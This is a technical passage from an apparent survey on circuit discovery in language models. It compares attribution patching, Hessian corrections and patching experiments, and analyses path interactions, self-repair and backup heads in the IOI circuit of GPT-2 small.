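Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error arises in the network after the patched component, so they argue that fixes for a component's own nonlinearity, including AtP\*, can't be enough. This is plausible for head outputs, because the head's own softmax comes before the patch. AtP\*'s softmax correction therefore has nothing to correct there. Their comparison with AtP\* is hard to interpret, both for this reason and because they describe GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues.

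For neurons, the evidence points the other way. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the curvature of the activation function and the curvature of the whole network, and a correction based on the first gave errors above 750%. But that correction leaves out a factor. If z is the neuron's input and h = f(z) is its output, the chain rule gives

d²Y/dz² = f″(z) · dY/dh + f′(z)² · d²Y/dh²

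They used f″(z) without multiplying it by dY/dh, which varies in size and sign between neurons. The correlation could therefore be low even if everything after the neuron were linear. Their medians suggest that the activation function causes most of the error. In Pythia-410M, the HVP correction reduced the error for neuron inputs from 35% to 12%, and measuring the change at the neuron's output reduced it to 4%.

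#### What the correction costs

Zhang and Wang say that one Hessian-vector product (HVP) can correct all components at once, using about three times the compute of a backward pass. But if δ contains the changes in all components, the correction Hδ gives for each component includes its interactions with the others. Isolating the corrections requires a separate product for each component, which takes at least as much compute as patching each one exactly. In their main experiments, Zhang and Wang count compute per head, and five HVP steps then take as much as ten-point integrated gradients, which they call infeasible on Llama-3.1 8B.

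They also propose saving time by correcting only the components with a high reliability score. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B, and correcting these reduced the median error by 10%, 24% and 30% respectively. In another experiment on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 40%. But the numerator of the reliability score is the correction, so anyone who has computed the score can apply a one-step correction without further computation. The score seems more useful for deciding which components need several steps or an exact patch.

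### Effect on circuit discovery

Better estimates don't necessarily change which components a researcher selects. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.57 both with and without the one-step correction. The correction helps mostly near the cutoff. The linear estimate found 19 of the true top 20 heads, and the corrected estimate found all 20.

Zhang and Wang also tested edge scores on six combinations of model and task from MIB, the circuit benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. For HVP, they computed each edge's correction separately. The table gives the CMD, which is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model.

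| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, MCQA | 0.086 | 0.070 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MCQA | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.092 | 0.051 |
| Gemma-2 2B, ARC-Easy | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
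| Mean | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.032 |

EAP-IG-inputs did better than plain EAP on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 but worse on all three Gemma-2 tasks, so their averages were almost equal. The lead of EAP-IG-inputs in Mueller and colleagues' averages came from IOI in Qwen-2.5, where their CMD for plain EAP was 0.15 instead of 0.041. The case for averaging gradients is therefore weaker than their results suggested, at least as measured by CMD.

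Five-step HVP had the lowest mean, although it estimates each edge's effect in isolation. A method evidently doesn't need to include joint effects in its scores, as EAP-IG does, to find good circuits. Exact edge patching measures the same isolated effects, so this result also makes it more likely that the method did so badly on IOI in Qwen-2.5 because Mueller and colleagues ran it on too few examples.

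## What interactions between paths are

A path score estimates the effect of changing one edge while every other edge stays the same. Adding the scores of several edges assumes that each edge would have the same effect if they all changed at once. In a nonlinear model, this can be false even when every score is exact.

The interaction between two changes is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, define it this way for pairs of edges. Measuring it takes four runs of the model (one with neither change, one with each change alone, and one with both) and no gradients.

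### The second-order expansion

Suppose several edges lead into one end node and add the changes δ₁, δ₂ and so on to the copy of the residual stream that only this node reads. Let g be the end-node gradient and H the Hessian of the metric with respect to that copy. To second order, the joint effect is

ΔY ≈ Σᵢ δᵢ · g + ½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHδᵢ + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ δᵢᵀHδⱼ

The first sum is the total of the path scores. The second contains each change's own curvature, which Zhang and Wang estimate with their correction. The third contains the interactions, with one term for each pair of edges. Better estimates of single edges, or exact path patching of one edge at a time, can recover the second sum but not the third.

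We can see all three parts by making B nonlinear in the earlier example network. A = 3e and Y = e + A + B stay the same, but B is now x²/16, where x = e + A. As e rises from 1 to 2, x rises from 4 to 8 and B rises from 1 to 4. The slope of B at x = 4 is still 0.5, so the scores of the two edges into B are the same as in the linear network.

| Edges changed | Path score | Own curvature | True effect |
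|---|---|---|---|
| e → B | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| A → B | 1.5 | 0.5625 | 2.0625 |
| Sum of the two rows | 2 | 0.625 | 2.625 |
| Both at once | | | 3 |

The interaction is 3 − 2.625 = 0.375. The cross term is also 0.375, the product of the two changes, 1 and 3, and the second derivative of B, 1/8. The match is exact only because B is quadratic. Tan and colleagues prove that, in general, the interaction equals the cross term with H averaged over every combination of partial changes. Using H from a single run is accurate for small changes, and the error shrinks with the cube of their size.

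The expansion also shows that dividing a change into smaller pieces can make each score very accurate without reducing the error in their sum. If n edges each carry an equal share of the same change, their own curvature makes up only 1/n of the total second-order error, and the interactions between them make up the rest. With 100 such edges, interactions account for 99% of that error.

Integrated gradients averages the slope between the two runs and gives the edges scores of 0.75 and 2.25, which correctly add up to 3. Each score is the edge's separate effect plus 0.1875, which is half of the interaction. A linear B with a slope of 0.75 would produce the same two scores with no interaction, so we can't tell from the scores that the edges depend on each other.

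### Products inside attention

Attention heads contain a simple source of interactions. If a query and a key both change, their dot product, which sets the attention score, changes by

(q + Δq) · (k + Δk) − q · k = Δq · k + q · Δk + Δq · Δk

The path score for an edge into the query is based on the first term, and the score for an edge into the key is based on the second. No single-edge score contains the third.

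Suppose the query and the key are both 0 in the corrupted run and both 3 in the clean run, measured along the one direction in which they match. The attention score, which is their product, rises from 0 to 9. Denoising either one alone leaves the score at 0, so the whole rise comes from their interaction. Noising either one alone lowers the score by 9, so the separate effects add up to −18, but the joint effect is −9. The gradient gives the correct single effects for both denoising and noising, because the product is linear in each factor. The softmax correction in AtP\* doesn't capture the interaction, since it combines a new query with the old keys.

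Nanda describes the name movers in IOI as computing such a combination. Their queries carry the information that "John" is duplicated, their keys carry which name is at each position, and the attention pattern depends on both.

The head then multiplies its attention weights by the values, so an edge into the values can also interact with an edge into the query or the keys. These edges enter different inputs of the head, often at different token positions, so a search limited to pairs of edges into the same input would miss these interactions. The product in a gated MLP also creates interactions, but between edges into the same input.

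### AND and OR

Two small functions show how far interactions can distort single-edge scores. In both cases, a node reads x, the sum of two inputs that are each 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. The function max(0, x − 1) outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, like an AND gate. The function min(x, 1) outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, like an OR gate.

| | AND: max(0, x − 1) | OR: min(x, 1) |
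|---|---|---|
| Denoising one input | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient score of each input, corrupted run | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Noising one input | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient score of each input, clean run | −1 | 0 |
| Noising both inputs | −1 | −1 |
| Interaction, in either direction | 1 | −1 |

The gradient scores match the exact single effects throughout this table, so linear approximation doesn't cause the wrong totals. For the AND gate, denoising scores add up to 0 and noising scores to −2, and neither matches the size of the true change. The OR gate has the same problem with the directions reversed. Integrated gradients gets both totals right, but it gives each input 0.5 in both gates, so its scores don't distinguish an AND from an OR.

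In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out what this means for circuit discovery, adding a third gate, ADDER, for inputs whose effects add. In their analysis, linear estimates find no edges of OR gates when noising and no edges of AND gates when denoising. Greedy searches such as ACDC find some of these missing edges. Once a noising search has removed one edge of an OR gate, the remaining edge carries the whole effect, so the search keeps it. Path scores, by contrast, all come from the same unpatched run, in which neither edge appears to have an effect.

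A circuit can pass the usual test while missing one of an OR gate's two edges. Chen and colleagues show that one edge per OR gate is enough if the test checks only whether the circuit reproduces the model's answer. But removing that circuit from the model leaves the other edge in place, so the model may still give the right answer.

One proposal is to search for edges by both noising and denoising, then compare the results. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. The two searches need matching cutoffs, because otherwise the one with the looser cutoff keeps ADDER edges that the other drops, and those edges are mislabeled as AND or OR.

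Even with matching cutoffs, many real edges probably won't fit one category. In the bent network, denoising e → B raises the metric by 0.5625, while noising it lowers the metric by 0.9375. The interaction is the difference, 0.375. This edge would count as AND with a cutoff of 0.7 but as ADDER with a cutoff of 0.5. It seems better to treat the gates as extremes and report the size of the interaction.

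### Edges in series and in parallel

The examples so far all involve parallel changes, where neither edge affects what the other carries. Two edges in series, such as e → A and A → B, can also interact because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a patch on the later edge may overwrite the effect of a patch on the earlier one.

Paths can interact even in a linear network. In the original example, with B = 0.5(e + A), denoising e → A raises the metric by 4.5 and denoising A → B raises it by 1.5. Denoising both raises it by only 4.5, because denoising e → A already gives B the clean output of A. The interaction is 4.5 − (4.5 + 1.5) = −1.5, which is the double counting described earlier. When noising, the separate effects are −4.5 and −1.5 and the joint effect is −4.5, so the interaction is +1.5.

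The two edges therefore resemble an OR gate when denoising and an AND gate when noising. Parallel AND and OR gates keep the same sign in both directions, so comparing the two can distinguish them from edges in series, at least in a network this simple.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" and has edges both in series and in parallel. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer reads both words and raises the logit of "Prize". The edge from "Nobel" to the head is in series with the edge from the head to the neuron. That second edge is parallel to the edge from "Peace" to the neuron, and the neuron acts as an AND gate on the two.

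When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the embeddings, the head and the neuron, while denoising single components finds only the neuron's output. Path patching can restore the answer by denoising two edges, "Nobel" to the head and "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then recomputes its output and passes it to the neuron. A noising test has to leave three edges clean, including the one from the head to the neuron.

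Nanda distinguishes parallel redundancy, where several heads carry the same information at once, from serial redundancy, where a later head takes over if an earlier one fails. He considers parallel redundancy easy to handle in patching. This is true if the component that reads the heads' outputs adds them up, but if it saturates, as in min(x, 1), noising the heads one at a time shows no effect.

#### Learning from shared inputs

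Tan and colleagues cite parallel edges into one input as a reason to treat circuit discovery as a graph problem. At a given token position, all pairs of edges into the same input share one Hessian and differ only in the two changes. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, might therefore learn a general rule for how such edges combine.

They trained one on small transformers with known circuits and tested it on 16 new cases. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.946, and it fell to 0.926 when they removed the connections that pass information between edges. Both figures varied by about 0.014 between training runs, so the gap is not large. Computing the curve with every possible cutoff gave a bigger drop, from 0.945 to 0.858.

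This is weak evidence that interactions matter for finding circuits. Tan and colleagues didn't measure any interactions, and they say the comparison doesn't prove that interactions are why the connections help. EAP-IG, which gives each edge a single score and doesn't score pairs, had the highest median in the main comparison.

### When interactions vanish

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give sufficient conditions for the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it to be zero. The same reasoning applies to any two parallel changes:

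- One of the changes is zero. An edge that carries the same signal in both runs can't interact with anything.
- The effects are additively separable, which means that the metric is a function of the first change plus a function of the second. Each function can be as curved as it likes. Two neurons that each respond to only one of the changes satisfy this if everything after them is linear.

A linear function, with or without an added constant, is a special case of the second condition. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also give an upper bound for cases where neither condition holds. The bound is the product of the sizes of the two changes and the strongest curvature anywhere in the region they span. Halving both changes cuts the bound to a quarter if that curvature stays the same.

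An interaction can be nonzero even when the curvature at the starting point is zero. The AND gate is flat at x = 0 and has a constant slope at x = 2, so its second derivative is zero in both runs, yet its interaction is 1. All the curvature is in the kink at x = 1. Tan and colleagues warn that their Hessian formula doesn't apply at such kinks, but the definition by four runs still works.

### Why nobody tests every combination

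With three or more changes, single effects and pair interactions aren't enough to determine the joint effect. For example, a node that computes max(0, x − 2) from three inputs needs all three to activate. Starting from the corrupted run, denoising any one or two has no effect, so every single effect and every pair interaction is zero. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the joint effect of a set of patches is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every group of two or more.

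The saturated attention weight from the previous section shows how much the larger groups can matter. The ten single effects account for about 0.06 of the joint rise of 0.995, and the 45 pair interactions account for about 0.57. The remaining 0.36 comes from the 968 groups of three or more.

The number of possible groups of edges doubles with each additional edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which form about 528 million pairs, and the number of possible groups has nearly 9,800 digits. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) reports 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a larger model for writing code. Those edges form about 7.5 trillion pairs.

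Estimating pairwise interactions takes less computation with second derivatives. Zhang and Wang leave the cross terms out of their correction because, they say, computing them for n components would take about n² Hessian-vector products. For parallel components, n products should be enough, because the product Hδⱼ is enough to compute the cross terms between j and all the others. But these terms describe curvature at one run only, so they can be badly wrong for large changes, and they omit interactions among three or more components.

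Bhaskar and colleagues avoid listing combinations. Their method gives every edge an adjustable weight that blends its clean and corrupted values. It then trains all the weights together to match the model's output with as few edges as possible. Since many edges change at once, their interactions affect which ones the method keeps.

On a varied set of IOI prompts, this method found circuits that were as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. Accounting for interactions may not explain all of the improvement, because the method also differs from EAP and ACDC in other ways. It returns a circuit, not a list of interactions. It also rewards small circuits, which favors dropping one edge of an OR gate, and in the analysis by Chen and colleagues, methods of this type recover OR gates only partially.

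### Can the choice of prompts remove interactions?

Nanda argues that choosing prompts carefully avoids much of the problem. If the clean and corrupted prompts contain the same names in the same places and differ only in which one is repeated, the name movers' queries change but the relevant keys don't. Then Δk is zero, the term Δq · Δk disappears, and a function of two features behaves like a function of one. He thinks strong dependence between features is normally a sign that the prompts need improving.

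For the "Nobel Peace" circuit, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest replacing only one of the two words at a time. If "Peace" is present in both prompts, denoising the head that copies "Nobel" restores the answer, although it had no effect when both words were random. The other input can be found with a second pair of prompts that differ only in "Peace". Together, the two pairs are enough to identify the whole AND gate, but neither measures the interaction.

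The same approach misses an OR gate if one input stays at 1 in both runs. Changing the other input moves x from 1 to 2, but min(x, 1) stays at 1, so noising and denoising both give zero, whichever input the experimenter varies. Only a pair of prompts that changes both inputs can show that they matter.

Changing one feature of the prompt can also change several features inside the model. Nanda acknowledges that a single feature may feed several later ones. In the bent network, the two runs differ only in e, but A depends on e, so B receives two changes that interact.

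On the IOI task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that interactions were much smaller when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names than when it used three unrelated names. Ranking heads by exact noising on the swapped prompts would leave all four induction heads outside the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit. With three unrelated names, induction head 5.5 ranks second. These heads contribute almost entirely through interactions with the rest of the model, so prompts that suppress interactions also make them look unimportant.

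Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming a circuit. To confirm a circuit, the experimenter noises everything outside it at once, so the result includes the interactions among all those components.

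## How large interactions are in trained models

The toy functions in the previous section show that interactions can outweigh single effects, but not whether they do in a trained language model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions for every attention head in several models, using exact patches instead of gradient estimates, so the errors they found would remain even if every path score matched its exact patch.

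### Splitting a noising effect in two

The measurement comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause on an outcome into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Here the cause is the change of prompt, the intermediate variable is one component, and the outcome is the metric.

In a transformer, the residual connection always provides a path around a component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call everything that goes around a component its bypass. A head's bypass includes the other heads in its layer.

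Four runs are enough to separate the effects. They combine a clean or corrupted component with a clean or corrupted bypass. The bent network from the previous section, with A = 3e, B = (e + A)²/16 and Y = e + A + B, gives these values of Y when the component is A:

| | A corrupted (3) | A clean (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass corrupted (e = 1) | 5 | 10.0625 |
| Bypass clean (e = 2) | 6.5625 | 12 |

Denoising A moves along the top row and raises Y by 5.0625. Noising A moves along the bottom row and lowers Y by 5.4375. The difference of 0.375 is the interaction between A and its bypass. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect (PIE), the noising effect the natural indirect effect (NIE), and the interaction INT:

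NIE = PIE + INT

Changing e while keeping A corrupted gives the bypass's own effect, 1.5625. The three parts add up to the total change: 5.0625 + 1.5625 + 0.375 = 7.

Calling the denoising effect "pure" is a convention and doesn't mean that it is more correct than the noising effect. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" exchanges the two effects, apart from their signs. A difference between the two effects means that the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

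The same algebra applies to a single edge if the bypass is everything except that edge. A path score computed in the clean run estimates the edge's noising effect, and one computed in the corrupted run estimates its denoising effect.

### How much the two rankings disagree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by their average noising effect and again by their average denoising effect. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

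The correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, and 0.603 for a task on gender bias. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. It was 0.513 for Greater-Than. The correlation was much lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI with unrelated names and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than. Size alone doesn't seem to explain this, since GPT-2 medium, which had the lowest value for IOI, is the second-smallest GPT-2.

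These correlations weight every head equally. Most heads have little effect on a given task, so a low correlation may partly reflect heads with near-zero effects changing order. The results for individual heads below show that the effects of important heads change too.

The pattern across tasks fits the bound from the previous section. With δ_M for the change in the component and δ_B for the change in its bypass, it is

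|INT| ≤ |δ_M| · |δ_B| · max |H|

Similar prompts keep both changes small. To test the effect of distance directly, Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six IOI heads from their clean to their corrupted values. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as expected if the curvature is roughly constant.

### Compiled models

Researchers often test circuit discovery methods on models whose true circuit they know. The Tracr compiler makes such models by translating short programs directly into transformer weights. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 Tracr programs from a public benchmark and found that in 99 of them every interaction was below 0.00001. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half the cases where patching a component changed the output.

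Tracr stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A patched component can therefore interact with its bypass only if some later operation combines the two, for example by comparing two counts. A method that recovers Tracr circuits perfectly may still fail on trained models, because Tracr circuits hardly test how it handles these interactions.

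### The IOI circuit, head by head

Vaidvanathan and colleagues got their detailed results from 1,000 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small. Each corrupted prompt had the same template as its clean prompt but unrelated names. The table gives average effects on the logit difference for some heads in the published circuit.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising effect (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
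| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | −2.28 | 0.29 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −1.56 | −0.47 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.82 | −0.44 | 0.38 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | −0.37 | 0.11 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.06 | 1.08 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | 0.37 | −1.25 |

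Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect of the 144 heads, but its interaction cancels nearly nine tenths of that effect, so the head ranks 12th by noising. Head 9.6 has the second-largest denoising effect, but corrupting it in the clean run makes the model slightly better at the task.

The S-inhibition, induction, duplicate token and previous token heads show the reverse, with small denoising effects and large interactions. This makes sense for these prompts because the metric compares "Mary" with "John", and neither name is in the corrupted prompt. Restoring the signal to avoid "John" therefore can't make the name movers copy "Mary".

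Each ranking therefore misses a different part of the circuit. Noising pushes the four backup heads that behave most like name movers from ranks 4–12 down to ranks 15–128. Denoising leaves eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads outside the top 26. Averages also hide variation between prompts, which for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads is larger than the average size of the denoising effect.

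Despite these interactions, the sum of the heads' individual effects is fairly close to their joint effect. The average noising effects of the 26 heads add up to 5.66, and corrupting all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. Positive and negative interactions largely offset each other here, so a sum close to the joint effect is not evidence that interactions are small.

The match does not hold when the rest of the model is included. Corrupting all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, which is less than corrupting the circuit alone does. The drop was smaller on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already corrupted. The usual faithfulness test measures their effect only with the circuit intact.

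### Which heads depend on each other

A head's INT describes its relationship with the rest of the model as a whole. To find which components are responsible, Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted heads in pairs and groups. They define cross-interaction as the change in one head's noising effect when another head is already corrupted.

All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with an induction, duplicate token or previous token head had negative cross-interactions, down to −0.50. Each head matters less without the other, as expected for heads in series. The negative name movers also depend on S-inhibition, as their harmful effects shrink by half without head 8.6.

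The largest reported change involves the name movers and head 10.7. Head 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 when the name movers are intact and raises it by 0.27 when all three are corrupted. If 10.7 only counteracted what the name movers wrote, corrupting them would shrink its effect to about zero, so most of this change could be the ordinary overlap between components in series. The change also supports a finding from Nanda's first exploration of path scores, an unexpected edge from head 9.9 to the queries of the negative name movers.

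MLPs interact as well. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, replacing the output of MLP 1 with its average over reference prompts lowered the metric by 0.37, and doing the same to MLP 2 lowered it by 0.52. Replacing both lowered it by 1.11, about a quarter more than the sum of the two separate drops, so each MLP partly makes up for the loss of the other.

### Self-repair

Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. They noticed it through ablation, which removes a component's signal by replacing its output with zeros, an average or a value from another prompt. In the original IOI study, ablating the name movers reduced performance less than expected, because the backup heads wrote more of the right name and the negative name movers suppressed it less.

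*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises later studies that looked for the effect outside this circuit. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described compensation between whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLPs lower the logit of the model's top prediction. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to the LayerNorm rescaling described earlier and another part to a small number of "anti-erasure" neurons. These neurons normally lower a token's logit, and do so less once the head that promoted the token is removed.

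For path scores, it matters whether the compensation is already active in the clean run. Suppose a head writes 4 towards the right answer and a later head writes −0.5 times what it reads, so the metric is 4 − 2 = 2. Ablating the first head lowers the metric by 2 instead of 4. This example is linear, so a gradient gives the correct total effect of 2.

We can replace the suppressing head with a backup that writes max(0, 3 − A), where A is the first head's output. In the clean run A is 4, so the backup writes nothing and its slope is zero. Ablating the first head makes the backup write 3, so the metric falls by only 1, whereas the gradient predicts a fall of 4. Ablating the backup alone has no effect, so its score is also zero.

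*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that much apparent self-repair resembles the behavior of the suppressing head. The opposition is already present in the clean model, and ablation reveals it by removing what it opposes. On IOI, all seven heads that followed the paper's predicted relationship showed this kind of existing opposition.

There is also evidence that both kinds occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt in Pythia-410M, one after another. As it removed more, the backup response grew and the heads that suppress copied tokens suppressed them less. By the tenth removal, almost none of the suppression was left.

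The same paper then removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads, which is close to path patching. The suppressing heads again suppressed less, but the average change in the backup heads was near zero or slightly negative, although they had responded clearly to a full ablation. The backup response must therefore depend on other routes, or on changes along several routes at once. Even an exact score for the direct edge between a retrieval head and a backup head would not capture this response.

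### Finding backups by removing the primary heads

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) use self-repair as a search method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They first prove that a backup component that does nothing in the clean run can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one. In their construction, the two have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, so no score computed from these quantities, including path scores, can separate them.

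Their method, CoAx, needs a set of primary heads to start from:

1. Ablate each remaining head in the intact model, and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate all the primary heads together, and use the result as a new reference.
3. Ablate each remaining head again, in addition to the primary heads, and measure the change from that reference.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

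On IOI, with the three name movers as the primary heads, this takes 283 forward passes per batch of prompts, not counting the clean run. It also captures the head's interactions of every order with the primary heads, without listing them, because the change between step 1 and step 3 includes them all.

Gong and colleagues measured the size of the effect by comparing joint and single ablations. They set the heads' outputs to zero and measured how far the logit difference fell from its intact-model value of 2.57.

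| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little damage, but removing both does almost twice the sum of the damage from each removal alone. For a random set of the same size, the effects were approximately additive, though the paper gives no figure.

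The model can still do the task without its name mover heads, even though they contribute most of the direct effect. The next table shows how much each of three groups of heads contributes directly to the logit difference.

| Heads | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backup heads gain 1.11, only about half of the repair. The other 133 heads gain 1.16. This group includes the negative name movers and its contribution was negative before, so much of its gain is probably reduced suppression.

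To check that the backup heads' response supports the answer, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze the eight backup heads at their clean outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. They also repeated the ranking with LayerNorm's scale factors frozen. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling explains little of that growth.

#### How well scores from the intact model do

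Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores rank the eight documented backup heads above the other 133 heads, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is random guessing. Single ablation reached 0.603, plain attribution patching 0.650, attribution patching with GradDrop 0.665, a version of EAP-IG for whole activations 0.581, and CoAx 0.941. CoAx's score fell to about 0.40 when they first removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, so its result depends on removing the right heads.

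The gradient methods performed much better with the same information. Ranking heads by the change in their attribution patching scores after removing the name movers gave 0.911. Doing the same with GradDrop gave 0.938, practically the same as CoAx. The linear estimate was evidently good enough for this ranking, and had done worse before because it was computed from a single state of the model.

Evidence outside IOI is more limited because no other circuit has documented backups. Gong and colleagues measured repair by freezing each head after an ablation, then compared these measurements with CoAx in twelve settings built from four kinds of head. The correlation was positive in eleven settings, but the average was only 0.12.

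### Do the two IOI results conflict?

Gong and colleagues plot the pairwise interactions in the IOI circuit and describe a strong block between name movers and backups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues find almost no interaction between the name movers and three of the backups, heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0. When they corrupted all three name movers, the noising effects of these heads changed by less than 0.02, although they are among the four backups that most resemble name movers.

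The other five backups changed more. Head 11.2, which hurts the task in the intact model, gained 0.60 and began to help. Head 10.2 gained 0.26, 10.6 gained 0.10, 11.9 gained 0.07 and 9.7 gained 0.03. The changes across all eight heads add up to about 1.06, and heads 11.2 and 10.2 account for four fifths of that.

A comparable figure from Gong and colleagues' results is the interaction between the name movers and the backups, 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. The two numbers aren't quite the same quantity, because the backups also interact with each other. Still, both papers find a positive interaction of similar size between the name movers and the backups as a group. They seem to disagree mainly because one reports individual heads and the other reports the group.

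Some differences in method also make the results look further apart than they are:

- **Replacement values.** Zero ablation removes everything a head writes. A patch from a prompt with unrelated names keeps what all such prompts have in common and adds a signal for another name, to which later heads may respond.
- **Signs.** The plot with the strong block shows only the size of each interaction. Heads that depend on each other in series would look the same as heads that replace each other.
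- **What counts as an effect.** CoAx measures changes in the whole output distribution, while the cross-interactions concern only the difference between two logits.

CoAx's high score does not require all eight backups to respond. Its top eight contained four of them and its top twenty about six, so some documented backups showed little growth there too. Using zeros as the replacement value probably did not determine this ranking, since other values gave scores between 0.96 and 0.97, but none of those values came from a matched prompt with unrelated names.

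The original labels may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effect on the logits after removing the name movers, using a cutoff they called arbitrary. A head can write more of the correct name after the ablation without changing its total effect, if later heads counteract the increase. So the results don't contradict each other, but they leave open whether heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 are backups in any sense beyond their direct effect. Running both kinds of ablation on the same prompts with the same metric would settle this.

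### Redundancy and synergy

Two heads can replace each other in one situation and depend on each other in another. A single signed number can't express this, because it can only give an average over the situations or the value for one of them. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues therefore give each pair two scores in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026).

One study ran GPT-2 small with every combination of ten heads from the IOI circuit ablated, 1,024 in all, replacing each ablated head's output with its average. Each pair of heads was therefore tested under 256 settings of the other eight. In each setting, the study compared the benefit of having both heads with the sum of the benefits of having each one alone. A pair's synergy score is the largest amount by which the joint benefit exceeds that sum in any setting, and its redundancy score is the largest amount by which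 it falls short.

| Pair | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous token | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

In the first and fourth rows, each head contributes more when the other is present, which agrees with the negative cross-interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found between the same kinds of head. Duplicate token and induction heads look like substitutes, which fits the published circuit, where both signal that a name has occurred before.

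Two name movers have sizeable scores for both redundancy and synergy, so their relationship changes with the state of the other heads. In Aghilar and colleagues' results, synergy is higher than redundancy for pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads, although they summarise pairs with the same role as mostly redundant.

Each score is an extreme over 256 settings, so one unusual combination of ablations can produce a high score even if the model never enters a similar state on real text. The ten heads include none of the eight documented backups, so the table isn't enough to settle the question about them.

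Aghilar and colleagues also score single heads, and head 9.6, a name mover, stands out again. In the least favourable setting, including it lowers the logit difference by 1.21. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also found that this head hurts task performance in the clean run, although they used a different kind of ablation.

### Remove the interactions or report them?

A researcher who wants one importance score per component has a reason to remove interactions, but each of the three ways to do so has a drawback. Using nearly identical prompts keeps interactions small but, as noted earlier, hides the induction heads in IOI. Using only denoising excludes the interaction with the bypass by definition, but misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Testing every combination of components would account for all interactions, but is possible only for a small number of components, such as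 the ten heads above.

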